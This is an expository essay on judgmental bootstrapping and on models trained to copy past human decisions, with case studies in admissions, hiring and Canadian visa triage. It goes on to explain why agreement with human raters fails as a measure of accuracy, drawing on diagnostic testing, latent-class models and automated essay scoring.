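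The random weights did about as well as the people's own weights, or better, in all four tasks. Equal weights did better still. In three tasks they beat a model fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases. Fitted weights are unreliable when there are few cases for each cue, and Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases per cue.

Random weights work because different sets of weights often produce similar scores. If two cues are uncorrelated, a score that gives the first cue double weight has a correlation of 0.80 with one that gives the second cue double weight. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which cues to look at but bad at combining them. The experts' useful contribution was to list the cues and identify whether each one should raise or lower the score.

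All these random models weighted each factor in the right direction, but a model of the judges might not. If judges wrongly treated nervousness as a sign of flight, the model would learn to do the same, and its perfect consistency would not correct the error.

### How often the model wins

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the equation with evidence from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping will improve judgments slightly "under almost any realistic task conditions". He argued that people could therefore use bootstrapping blindly where outcomes are missing or vague. The improvement is relative to the person being modeled, so a model of a poor judge can do better than the judge and still predict poorly.

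Later reviews support the claim on average. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for the models of them. The average values were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C.

Most of these tasks came from laboratories, which may have favoured the models, because experimenters who invent a task usually leave no useful information outside the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth also assumed a C of zero for many experiments that did not report one, and they calculated the models' accuracy from the equation without testing the models on new cases.

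After allowing for differences between tasks, they found that experts were more consistent than novices but did not match the outcomes any better. A model that copies an experienced officer may therefore fit more closely than one that copies a beginner, without being any more accurate. Across tasks, however, groups with higher consistency tended to have a higher G (the correlation was 0.42), so consistency is a weak indicator of G.

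Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback on their accuracy, because few professionals get such feedback at work. The 35 studies they included covered 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The models' average gain over the judges was 0.07, and they count the model as better in 42 of the 52 tasks, although several of those gains round to zero.

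Novices gained 0.12 on average, while experts gained 0.03, with a margin of error that includes zero. Some of the largest gains came from students estimating runners' marathon times. Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error in a subset of the studies. This second estimate put the overall gain at 0.23 and suggested that experts benefit more than novices. The corrected figure applies to error-free measurements, which no agency has, so the smaller, uncorrected figure is a better guide to what a real tool would achieve.

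A few studies have tested such models at work. Armstrong reports three in which bootstrapping improved companies' production decisions.

### When the person does better

The model does worse than the person when the person knows something useful that the model leaves out. In the bail case, this might be the sister's offer of a room, which a model built from X cannot use. If the judge gives the offer the right weight, C rises, and replacing the judge with the model discards that knowledge.

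A person can also use the recorded facts in a way a linear model cannot copy. Suppose a missed court date is a bad sign for a defendant with a stable address but means little for one who was homeless and never received the notice. A judge who understands this is using a valid non-linear pattern, because the meaning of one fact depends on another.

Both kinds of knowledge lower R_s because they make a linear model of the judge fit less well. Carelessness does too, so R_s alone can't distinguish a careless judge from a perceptive one. Only C can, and calculating it requires outcome data, so an agency without that data can't check whether its own staff are among the exceptions.

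In the worked example, C would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.31 before the judge matched the model. Values that high seem unusual. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.17 in tasks that involved experts. The average was 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or interpret the cues themselves and 0.03 where researchers supplied them.

The model is sometimes less accurate than the judge. In one of Goldberg's seven groups of patients, the typical psychologist had an accuracy of 0.20, compared with 0.13 for the typical model. G was very low, at 0.24, and C was 0.19, so about half of the psychologists' accuracy came from something the linear model didn't capture. Kaufmann and Wittmann list several other groups of judges who outperformed their models, including people who estimated IQ from inkblot tests, managers who chose life insurance salesmen and examiners who interpreted lie detector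 charts.

Whether a model beats the judge it copies can depend on how researchers scale the cues. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time, and models of the officers were right 72 percent of the time. But some of the ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled those ratios, 72 percent of the models beat their officers. Dawes, who recounts the dispute, adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

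In the Hodgkin's disease study, three pathologists recorded features of slides from 193 patients and rated the severity of each case. Their ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, models of the pathologists did no better (the difference was −0.01). But Dawes reports that the recorded features did predict survival when a researcher fitted a model to the survival times. The pathologists had recorded useful information but combined it badly, and models fitted to their ratings reproduced that error.

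A more flexible model can learn non-linear patterns and so copy a judge more closely than a linear one can. Economists have found that such a model of bail judges can also outperform the judges themselves. But flexibility does not supply the missing facts in Z, and the model can learn a mistaken pattern as easily as a valid one. A résumé screener trained on an employer's past selections has the same limits.

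### Using the model where no outcome exists

In many legal decisions, such as whether a workplace was hostile or whether someone was entitled to disability benefits, there is no outcome to predict. For these cases, Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose training a flexible model on the past decisions of courts and similar bodies, leaving out things that should not matter, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day or a recent football result. The prediction then estimates what share of the court's judges would decide each way.

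The model would find unusual decisions for human judges to review, but would not decide cases itself. If it gives an asylum application a 95 percent chance of success, a refusal goes near the top of the review list and a grant goes near the bottom. The method also avoids the problem of selective labels, because every case has a decision.

Laqueur and Copus define an error as a decision that most judges would reject. They defend this definition partly with Condorcet's jury theorem. If three judges vote independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time, and adding more judges raises that figure. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 35 percent of the time, and adding more judges lowers it. Pooling decisions therefore helps only if the judges are more often right than wrong about the kind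 of case in question.

Laqueur and Copus also found evidence that a whole parole board can err in the same direction. In *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, they used data on people the New York State Parole Board released on parole from 2012 to 2015 to build a model that predicts arrests within three years. They estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the overall or violent felony arrest rate, while also eliminating racial disparities in release.

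A model trained on that board's decisions would have learned to expect denials for many of the low-risk people the board kept in prison, so a review system that flagged unusual decisions would have missed them. The New York estimate is limited because arrests are an imperfect record of crime and the board may have had reasons other than risk for keeping someone in prison. But if the board was trying to judge risk, its error was systematic, and making its decisions more consistent would have preserved that error.

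Laqueur and Copus respond to the worry about built-in bias by noting that people still make every decision under their proposal, and that the model can learn from new decisions as judges' views change. This keeps the model from preserving outdated views, but it does not correct a mistake that judges still share. Their method is much better suited to finding a single judge who refuses nearly everyone than to finding a group that almost all judges turn down.

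### Adding outcomes from somewhere else

Sometimes outcomes are available in one setting but missing in another. For instance, a shop chain opening its first branch abroad has sales figures only from home. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for such cases called model-assisted judgmental bootstrapping. An expert looks at predictions for a similar case from the old setting, then makes an estimate for the new one. Researchers fit a model to these estimates and use it for later predictions.

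In their experiment, 1,440 people in the United States estimated the average high temperature in each month for three cities. One city was in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half of the design tested model assistance, in which participants could choose a large US city and see its temperature curve before answering. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city.

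Seeing a US curve reduced the average error from 16.1 to 12.7 degrees Fahrenheit. It reduced the error most for US cities, by 4.8 degrees, and least for southern cities, by 2.0. Smoothing the estimates reduced the error much less, by 0.75 degrees for people who worked alone and 0.63 for those who had seen a US curve. Smoothing helped most with southern cities and had no clear effect on US ones.

The two steps correct different errors. Smoothing removes irregular jumps from month to month, but if someone thinks July is the hottest month in Sydney, the smooth curve will still peak in the wrong season. The US curve adds real temperature data, so it can correct a mistaken belief as well as an erratic guess if the chosen city resembles the new one. For southern cities, the average error was still more than 14 degrees after both steps.

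The experiment is a limited test of bootstrapping, because the researchers fitted each curve to the same 12 months it then predicted and never tested it on a new city. Most participants also had no special knowledge of climate, and their adjustments to the US curves did little to improve predictions for cities in the Southern Hemisphere. But adjustments by the tenth of participants who scored highest on a weather quiz greatly reduced the error, presumably because these participants knew to reverse the seasons.

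## Admissions, hiring and visa tools trained on past selections

A tool trained to match selectors' past choices will reproduce any mistakes they make consistently, which can include prejudice. If selectors usually mark down applicants from one group, a tool that does the same will match their choices more closely than one that doesn't. This can happen even if the application form doesn't record the group, because a surname, birthplace or college can indicate it.

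### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's, a medical school in London, had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and offered places to about 70 percent of those, so most rejections happened at the first reading of the application form.

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the readers, wrote a computer program to take over that first reading. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) describe the program in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. Franglen wanted to save time, and the school also hoped to remove inconsistencies between staff. He analysed how staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 percent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

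The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, applicants with a non-European name could lose 15 points, and women lost 3 points on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the program by chance in November 1986, when he passed an office where an administrator was using it. In Collier (2020), *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, he recalls asking the administrator to enter the same application twice. Lower scores were better, and the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would lead to an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman, which would not. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties.

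Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated discrimination. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Each year, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted the findings. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

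For several years the program's close match with the panel had counted in its favour. In 1979 the program and the panel graded the same applicants, and administrators took the match as proof that the program could replace the panel. The comparison was fair evidence that the program would choose much the same people with less work, but the school had not checked whether the panel chose well. If Franglen had removed the penalty for foreign names, the program would have been fairer but would probably have matched the panel less closely, and so done worse on the school's test.

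IEEE Spectrum reports that the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95 percent of the time, but the editorial gives a correlation, which does not measure how many applicants would have received the same decision from both.

A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. A later internal review found that names and birthplaces affected the score, but Franglen assured the reviewers that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, which meant that staff had been discriminating before the school adopted the program. Lowry and Macpherson likewise write that the program introduced no new bias.

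The program may still have made the discrimination more consistent, because it penalized every applicant with a foreign name. Human readers vary, so some of those applicants would have reached a reader who didn't care about names.

The program also made the discrimination much easier to prove. At St George's, 12 percent of students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster, another London medical school. Judged by student numbers alone, St George's would have looked relatively fair. Other schools may have discriminated more without ever writing their preferences down as a points system.

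Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done as doctors. The case against the penalty did not depend on knowing this, because the law forbade the school to treat applicants differently by race or sex. But outcome data would have helped test whether the other things the panel rewarded had anything to do with becoming a good doctor.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a more famous case, though the public evidence is thinner. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014 an Amazon team built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from patterns in résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as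 in the name of a women's college or club.

Amazon edited the tool to ignore such words but could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways, and had abandoned the project by early 2017. A model that can no longer use one clue to an applicant's sex can often use another, such as a sport or writing style.

The report describes the résumés but does not specify whether the models predicted who got an interview, who got a job or something else. According to the report, the tool was returning almost random results when Amazon shut it down. The Amazon case is therefore weaker evidence than the St George's case that a tool can closely copy past selectors, including their prejudices.

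### Visitor visas to Canada

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) trained a more cautious tool on past selections. In 2018 it began using the tool to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. The tool can approve part of an application but cannot refuse one.

McEvenue and Mann (2021), in *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, describe how IRCC built the tool. McEvenue was a policy director at the department and Mann a government lawyer. For the Chinese model, IRCC used more than 180,000 applications on which its Beijing office had made final decisions between January 2015 and December 2017. IRCC used the model to look for factors that led to near-unanimous approval by officers. A senior officer reviewed the resulting rules before IRCC used them.

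A new application first goes through separate checks that send complicated cases, such as an adult travelling with a child, straight to an officer. The model sorts the rest into three groups by complexity. For the simplest group, the tool automatically approves eligibility, meaning the applicant meets the conditions for the visa. An officer then checks only admissibility, which covers matters such as criminal records and security. Officers decide everything in the other two groups. By late 2019, the model had sorted more than 160,000 applications and approved the eligibility of over 55,000, about a third.

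IRCC checks the tool mainly by comparing it with officers. Each day officers review a random 10 percent of the cases it has processed, and McEvenue and Mann report that the officers agree with it 99.5 percent of the time. At that rate, officers would have disagreed with about 275 of the 55,000 approvals if they had reviewed them all. Nalbandian, who interviewed officials for *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021), adds that IRCC wants at least 99 percent agreement and that the officers do not know the tool has already approved the files.

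This is a better test than ICE's override rate because the reviewing officers don't see the tool's answer, so it cannot influence them. But according to Nalbandian, the sample contains only approved files, so officers cannot find eligible applicants whom the tool failed to approve. And if officers share a mistaken belief about who is a safe visitor, they will repeat that mistake in the review.

The department also collects some data on outcomes. Canadian law requires visitors to show that they will leave when their permitted stay ends, and IRCC feeds data about approved visitors who break the terms of their stay back into the system. McEvenue and Mann report that such problems were very rare among the cases the model handled. This is better evidence of accuracy than the 99.5 percent figure, but they don't give the rate or compare it with the rate among visitors whom officers approved in the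 usual way.

The feedback covers only people who received a visa. Suppose officers in Beijing had often refused unmarried farmers who would have gone home on time. Those farmers never travelled, so no record could show that the refusals were mistakes. The model would send applications from unmarried farmers to officers rather than class them as routine approvals, and the officers might go on refusing them.

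The tool never refuses anyone, so it would contribute to such a mistake mostly by delaying the application. That delay could be substantial, since IRCC told Parliament in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that the system made eligibility checks on simple files 87 percent faster. Officers might also take a referral as a warning, though IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) says the department trains them not to.

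Canada's National Research Council reviewed the method in 2018 and called it excellent, but Nalbandian points out that the council is itself a government body. IRCC also has specialists check the rules for discriminatory effects. In *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, a brief to a parliamentary committee, the lawyer Bellissimo (2022) is more sceptical because the training data come from officers' past decisions. The brief cites focus groups in which IRCC staff reported that colleagues called certain African countries "the dirty 30".

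Those remarks are not evidence about decisions in Beijing, but they became more relevant in January 2022, when IRCC added a third model for applicants from all other countries. According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, no independent review has yet examined whether the sorting produces uneven results across groups.

### How inconsistent screeners can help a model

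A model trained on biased selections need not repeat the bias. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, trained a model on a company's past hiring records for white-collar jobs and then tested it on new applicants. Applicants whom the model rated highly were randomly assigned either to go straight to an interview or to pass a human screener first.

Candidates chosen by the model were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18 percent more likely to accept one. Those hired were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Much of the gain came from unconventional candidates, such as people from less prestigious colleges or without an employee referral. Past screeners had been biased but inconsistent in judging these candidates.

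Cowgill argues that screeners' inconsistency made this possible. Noise only lowers a person's accuracy in the lens model, but in training data it can work like a small accidental experiment. A screener who usually rejects a certain kind of applicant will occasionally let one through, and the company then finds out how that person does.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications from graduates of famous colleges and 1,000 from everyone else. If it interviewed them all, 20 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second would pass. Its screeners prefer famous colleges. The table shows what the company's records would contain if the screeners applied that preference more or less consistently.

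| Screeners | Interviewed: famous colleges | Interviewed: others | Passed: famous colleges | Passed: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent | 500 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Slightly noisy | 450 | 50 | 90 | 15 |
| Very noisy | 300 | 250 | 60 | 75 |

A model trained to predict who got an interview will favor applicants from famous colleges, whichever screeners the company had. A model trained to predict who passed the interview, using only the people interviewed, will show that applicants from other colleges do better, provided that at least some of them were interviewed. If the screeners rejected every applicant from those colleges, the model has no data on how they would have done.

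Builders sometimes count everyone who did not pass as a failure, including people who never had an interview. A model trained this way would still rate applicants from famous colleges higher if the screeners were slightly noisy (90 passes from famous colleges against 15 from others). It would rate the other applicants higher only if the screeners were very noisy (60 against 75). This fits Cowgill's conclusion that a model can remove a bias in past decisions only when those decisions are noisy enough, and may otherwise make the bias worse.

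The slightly noisy screeners must also have chosen those 50 people by luck rather than insight. If they chose them because they were exceptional, we could infer little about the other 950 from the group's 30 percent pass rate. Cowgill warns in an earlier paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), that experts' decisions may make poor training data if the experts are too consistent.

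Interviewers decide who passes an interview, so those who share the screeners' prejudice can also overlook a candidate's ability. The productivity results are important to Cowgill's case because they depend less on what the company thought of someone before hiring them.

### Trying unfamiliar candidates on purpose

The economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman designed a hiring algorithm that deliberately selects candidates it has little data on, so a company can learn about them without relying on its screeners to pick them by mistake. They used records from a large company that rejected 95 percent of applicants for professional jobs on their CVs alone. Only about 10 percent of the people it interviewed received an offer, so there was plenty of room to choose better interviewees.

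The study compared three algorithms, according to MIT Sloan. One learned from past data and then stayed the same. Another kept learning during the test from the hiring results of applicants selected for interview. The third, the exploring algorithm, also kept learning but gave extra credit to applicants whose quality was uncertain.

Suppose an applicant from a familiar university has an estimated 12 percent chance of being hired, give or take 2 points, and a second applicant, with an unusual background, has an estimated 9 percent chance, give or take 6. An ordinary model picks the first applicant. The exploring algorithm adds the margin to each estimate, gets 14 and 15, and picks the second applicant. If the company interviews many people with similar backgrounds to the second applicant and hires few, their estimate and margin both fall, and the algorithm stops choosing them.

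Li, Raymond and Bergman found that the exploring algorithm selected a more diverse group of candidates than the company's own screeners did, and that its candidates were more likely to be hired. Algorithms that learned from results without exploring less familiar groups also raised the hiring rate, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

The historical records used in the test had hiring results only for interviewed applicants, so the researchers had to estimate how some of the algorithms' choices would have turned out. Being hired also depended on the interviewers' approval, so the algorithm could learn their prejudices.

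A tool can learn to correct a past bias, rather than copy it, only if its builder uses results from after the selection. Franglen used none, so even a very inconsistent panel at St George's could not have helped his program find better students. Enough people from the disfavoured group must also have been selected for the tool to learn from their results. Cowgill's model relied on inconsistent screeners to let them through, while the exploring algorithm can select them itself.

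### Hiring studies from 2025 and 2026

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) reverses the test that St George's used. It considers a firm whose algorithm shortlists applicants for a hiring manager to choose from. If two algorithms predict applicants' true quality equally well, the firm should buy the one whose scores correlate less with the manager's, because it adds information that the manager doesn't already have. Training the algorithm on managers' evaluations raises that correlation and weakens the gain in diversity from shortlisting equal numbers from each group. This is a mathematical result, and it depends on knowing that the two algorithms are equally accurate, which a firm without outcome data can't check.

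Some traits that screeners look for may even predict worse results. *Decision Traces* (2026) linked the information that employers used to screen insurance agents to the agents' later results. It found that résumé keywords that stand in for experience predicted worse results, which it calls "keyword anti-predictivity". A model fitted to the choices of recruiters who favor those keywords would also give higher scores to applicants who use them. The finding covers only one occupation, and experience may well be more useful in others.

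When many employers use the same supplier, an applicant also loses the chance that a different screener will judge them differently. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms, and found clear racial disparities. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for rejection every time, more than chance would produce. For comparison, if ten independent screeners each rejected half of all applicants, only about one person in a thousand would be rejected by all ten. The disparities alone do not show whether the algorithms learned them from past hiring decisions.

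Recruiters who use a biased tool may also become a worse source of new training data. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes research in which AI recommendations changed reviewers' idea of a qualified candidate. A new model trained on those reviewers' choices would partly copy the old one, as could happen with ICE's tool. Its training data would contain fewer of the inconsistent decisions that Cowgill's method needs.

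One response is to avoid using past selections. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audits a CV sorter that doesn't train on historical outcomes or filter anyone out. It ranks applications for a human reader, who also sees the score and any disagreements about it. The sorter therefore can't learn old prejudices from an employer's records, but it also can't learn from how past recruits turned out.

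## Why agreement with people does not measure accuracy

St George's and Canada's immigration department both judged their tools mainly by comparing them with staff decisions. This shows very little about accuracy, because an excellent tool and a very poor one can agree with staff equally often, depending on how often staff are wrong and how often the tool is wrong in the same cases.

### The arithmetic of yes-or-no decisions

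Suppose that every case has one right answer, either yes or no. The human is wrong in a share h of the cases, the tool is wrong in a share t, and both are wrong together in a share b. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same, so the human and the tool agree whenever both are wrong and whenever both are right. To find how often both are right, start with 1, subtract h and t, then add b once, because the subtraction removed the shared errors twice. Adding the cases where both are wrong gives:

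agreement = (1 − h − t + b) + b = 1 − h − t + 2b

In every row of this table, the human is wrong in 20 percent of cases.

| Tool | Tool wrong (t) | Both wrong (b) | Agreement | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the human | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Perfect tool | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Errors independent of the human's | 5% | 1% | 77% | 95% |
| Never wrong when the human is wrong | 3% | 0% | 77% | 97% |
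| Always wrong when the human is wrong | 43% | 20% | 77% | 57% |

If the tool's errors are independent of the human's, the tool is no more likely to fail in the cases the human gets wrong than in the others. It then fails in 5 percent of the 20 percent of cases the human gets wrong, so both are wrong in 1 percent of all cases.

The last three tools all agree with the human 77 percent of the time. With that figure, the formula gives t = 3% + 2b, where b can be anything from zero to 20 percent, the human's total error rate. The error rate of such a tool can therefore be anything from 3 to 43 percent. Knowing both the agreement rate and the human's error rate isn't enough to tell whether the tool is far better than the human or only a little better than a coin toss.

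Very high agreement is more informative, because a tool's error rate can't differ from people's by more than the rate at which they disagree. Canadian officers agreed with 99.5 percent of the visa tool's approvals that they reviewed, so on those files the tool's error rate was within half a percentage point of theirs. That is reassuring if the officers were nearly always right, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they were.

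The perfect copy makes 200 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, and comparing it with the human reveals none of them. The tool with independent errors makes only 50 mistakes, but it disagrees with the human in 230 cases. The human is wrong in 190 of those, so an agency that counts every disagreement as a fault in the tool would mostly be changing correct answers.

Correcting a tool's errors can also lower its agreement score. If the tool and the human make the same error in 1% of cases and a builder corrects the tool, agreement falls by one percentage point, because the tool is now right where the human is still wrong. Correcting an error that only the tool makes raises agreement.

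A team that picks the version with the highest agreement will tend to pick one that shares the human's mistakes. Suppose the human is wrong in 20 percent of yes-or-no cases, and two versions of a tool are each wrong in 10 percent. The version whose errors are independent of the human's agrees with the human 74 percent of the time, while the version that errs only where the human errs agrees 90 percent of the time. A third version, wrong in 18 percent of cases but only where the human is wrong, would agree 98 percent of the time and be chosen over both.

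### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers know this problem well because they often have to compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that is sometimes wrong. The reference standard, or gold standard, is the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a disease. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it identifies, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Measuring either requires a trustworthy reference standard. Walter and Irwig, in a review of the problem, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

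The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, tells companies in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) not to use the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" when they have compared a test with something other than a reference standard. They should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead. The calculation is the same, but the different names show that nobody has measured correctness. The guidance notes that "two tests could agree and both be wrong". It adds that a new test will agree poorly with an old one if the new test is better, and may also agree poorly if it is worse. No statistical method can determine which from the comparison alone.

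This problem affected early computer diagnosis. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) points out that researchers exaggerate a computer's errors when they compare its diagnoses with a physician's and assume the physician is right.

The FDA also discourages companies from reporting only an overall agreement figure. Suppose a doctor finds a disease in 20 of 1,000 patients, and a new test finds it in none. The test agrees with the doctor on 98 percent of patients, although it has missed everyone the doctor considers ill.

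Rechecking only the disagreements with a better method, a practice called discrepant resolution, cannot establish a tool's error rate because it misses the errors that the human and the tool share. Suppose both judge the same 1,000 cases and disagree on 230. The recheck finds the tool right in 190 of these and the human right in 40, so the tool makes 150 fewer mistakes. If their errors are independent, 10 of the 770 agreements are also wrong, and the tool's error rate is 5 percent. If 100 of the agreements are wrong instead, its error rate is 14 percent, but the recheck gives the same results. According to the FDA, there is no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, and researchers must also check at least some of the agreements. An agency that reviews only its overrides also misses the errors that its staff and the tool share.

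A panel of experts can provide a better standard than a single rater because it can average out individual slips and use later information, such as how the patient's illness developed. The FDA wants any such standard to be independent of the new test's results, since a panel that has seen those results may lean toward them. Even an independent panel will reproduce a mistake that the whole profession makes.

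### Estimating errors without the right answers

Inter-rater agreement measures how much raters' judgments vary. If two raters each get 20 percent of yes-or-no cases wrong and their errors are independent, they agree 68 percent of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree. We can therefore work out their error rates from their agreement rate only if we already know how their errors are related.

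With three raters, assuming independence makes it possible to work out how often each one is wrong without knowing a single right answer. Suppose that each rater errs equally often on yes cases and no cases. Let c be 1 minus twice a rater's error rate, so that a perfect rater has a c of 1 and a coin-tosser has a c of 0. If the errors are independent, then for any two raters:

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁ × c₂

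If raters A and B agree 74 percent of the time, A and C 66 percent, and B and C 62 percent, the products of their c values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of A's c. A's c is therefore 0.8, and A's error rate is 10 percent. The same steps give error rates of 20 percent for B and 30 percent for C.

Statisticians call this a latent-class model because each case's true class is latent, or unobserved. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for patient records, where a question may have more than two possible answers. The algorithm starts with rough answers, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps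 until the estimates settle.

Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough to estimate the tests' error rates if researchers use them in two populations, one where the disease is more common than in the other. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium. Their model estimated that about 3 percent of people in the school district and 72 percent in the sanatorium were infected, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of infected people and the Tine 3.1 percent. In a separate study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis doctors had confirmed by growing the bacteria, the Mantoux missed 3.0 percent and the Tine 3.3 percent.

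The result is impressive for a method that never used a confirmed diagnosis. But Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, while their own example used two skin tests. The check on confirmed patients also covered missed cases but not false alarms.

All these methods also require the analyst to assume that the raters are right more often than wrong, because the model would fit the same data equally well if every right answer were swapped for the wrong one. If most raters misjudge a type of case, the model will label their mistake as correct.

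Shared errors make raters look more accurate than they are. Suppose all three raters misjudge the same 10 percent of cases and err independently in a ninth of the rest. Each is then wrong in 20 percent of cases, and any two agree about 82 percent of the time. From that agreement rate, the calculation above gives each an error rate of about 10 percent, because it misses the mistakes they all make.

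*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated a medical version of the problem. It generated results for four similar blood tests, which tended to miss the same infected patients, and for a bacterial culture with independent errors. A model that assumed all five tests were independent underestimated the culture's specificity, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true value in only about 8 percent of simulations. When the culture found an infection that the blood tests had all missed, the model tended to count the result as a false alarm. A tool that correctly disagrees with officers who tend to make the same mistakes would look inaccurate for the same reason.

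Statisticians can build models that allow for shared errors, but then they have to choose how the errors are related. Keddie and colleagues compared six such choices for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, using data from 320 patients in Thailand. The estimated sensitivity of a culture ranged from 60 to 74 percent. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different answers, so it recommends reporting a range.

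Latent-class models are still worth using, because in the simulations, wrongly assuming independence did much less damage than treating the culture as perfect. The models are least suitable when one of the raters is a tool trained on the other raters' decisions, because the tool's errors come partly from theirs.

### Automated essay scoring

Schools and testing agencies use computers to score essays, and they usually judge the computer by how closely its scores match those of human raters. The common measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

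In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) calculated how high this measure can go when the human scores are noisy. In a simulation, two raters scored 1,000 essays from 0 to 10, with independent random errors. The table compares how well the raters matched each other with how well two automated scorers would match the raters' average scores.

| Size of raters' random errors (standard deviation) | Two raters | Scorer as noisy as one rater | Perfect scorer |
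|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 points | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 3 points | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Even a perfect scorer's agreement with human raters falls short of 1, because the raters' scores contain noise. An average of two raters' scores contains less noise than a single score, so a scorer no better than one rater agrees more with that average than the two raters agree with each other. A company can therefore truthfully report that its product matches people better than people match one another, even if the product is only as accurate as an ordinary rater.

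Uto's true score is the average that a whole population of raters would give. This suits an exam whose purpose is to apply that population's standard. But if nearly all raters give too much credit for long words, the "true" score will be too high for essays that use them, and a scorer that gives no extra credit for long words will appear less accurate. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), which reviews studies of newer graders built on language models, also uses agreement with people as its reference point, though it notes that the raters disagree among themselves.

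Companies advertise agreement too. The press release *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (EdTech Chronicle, 2026) reports that CoGrader's product came within one point of the official score on 98.3 percent of 1,764 answers from the Texas state exams. How impressive this is depends on the scoring scale. On a question marked from 0 to 2, a grader that gave every answer a 1 would always be within one point.

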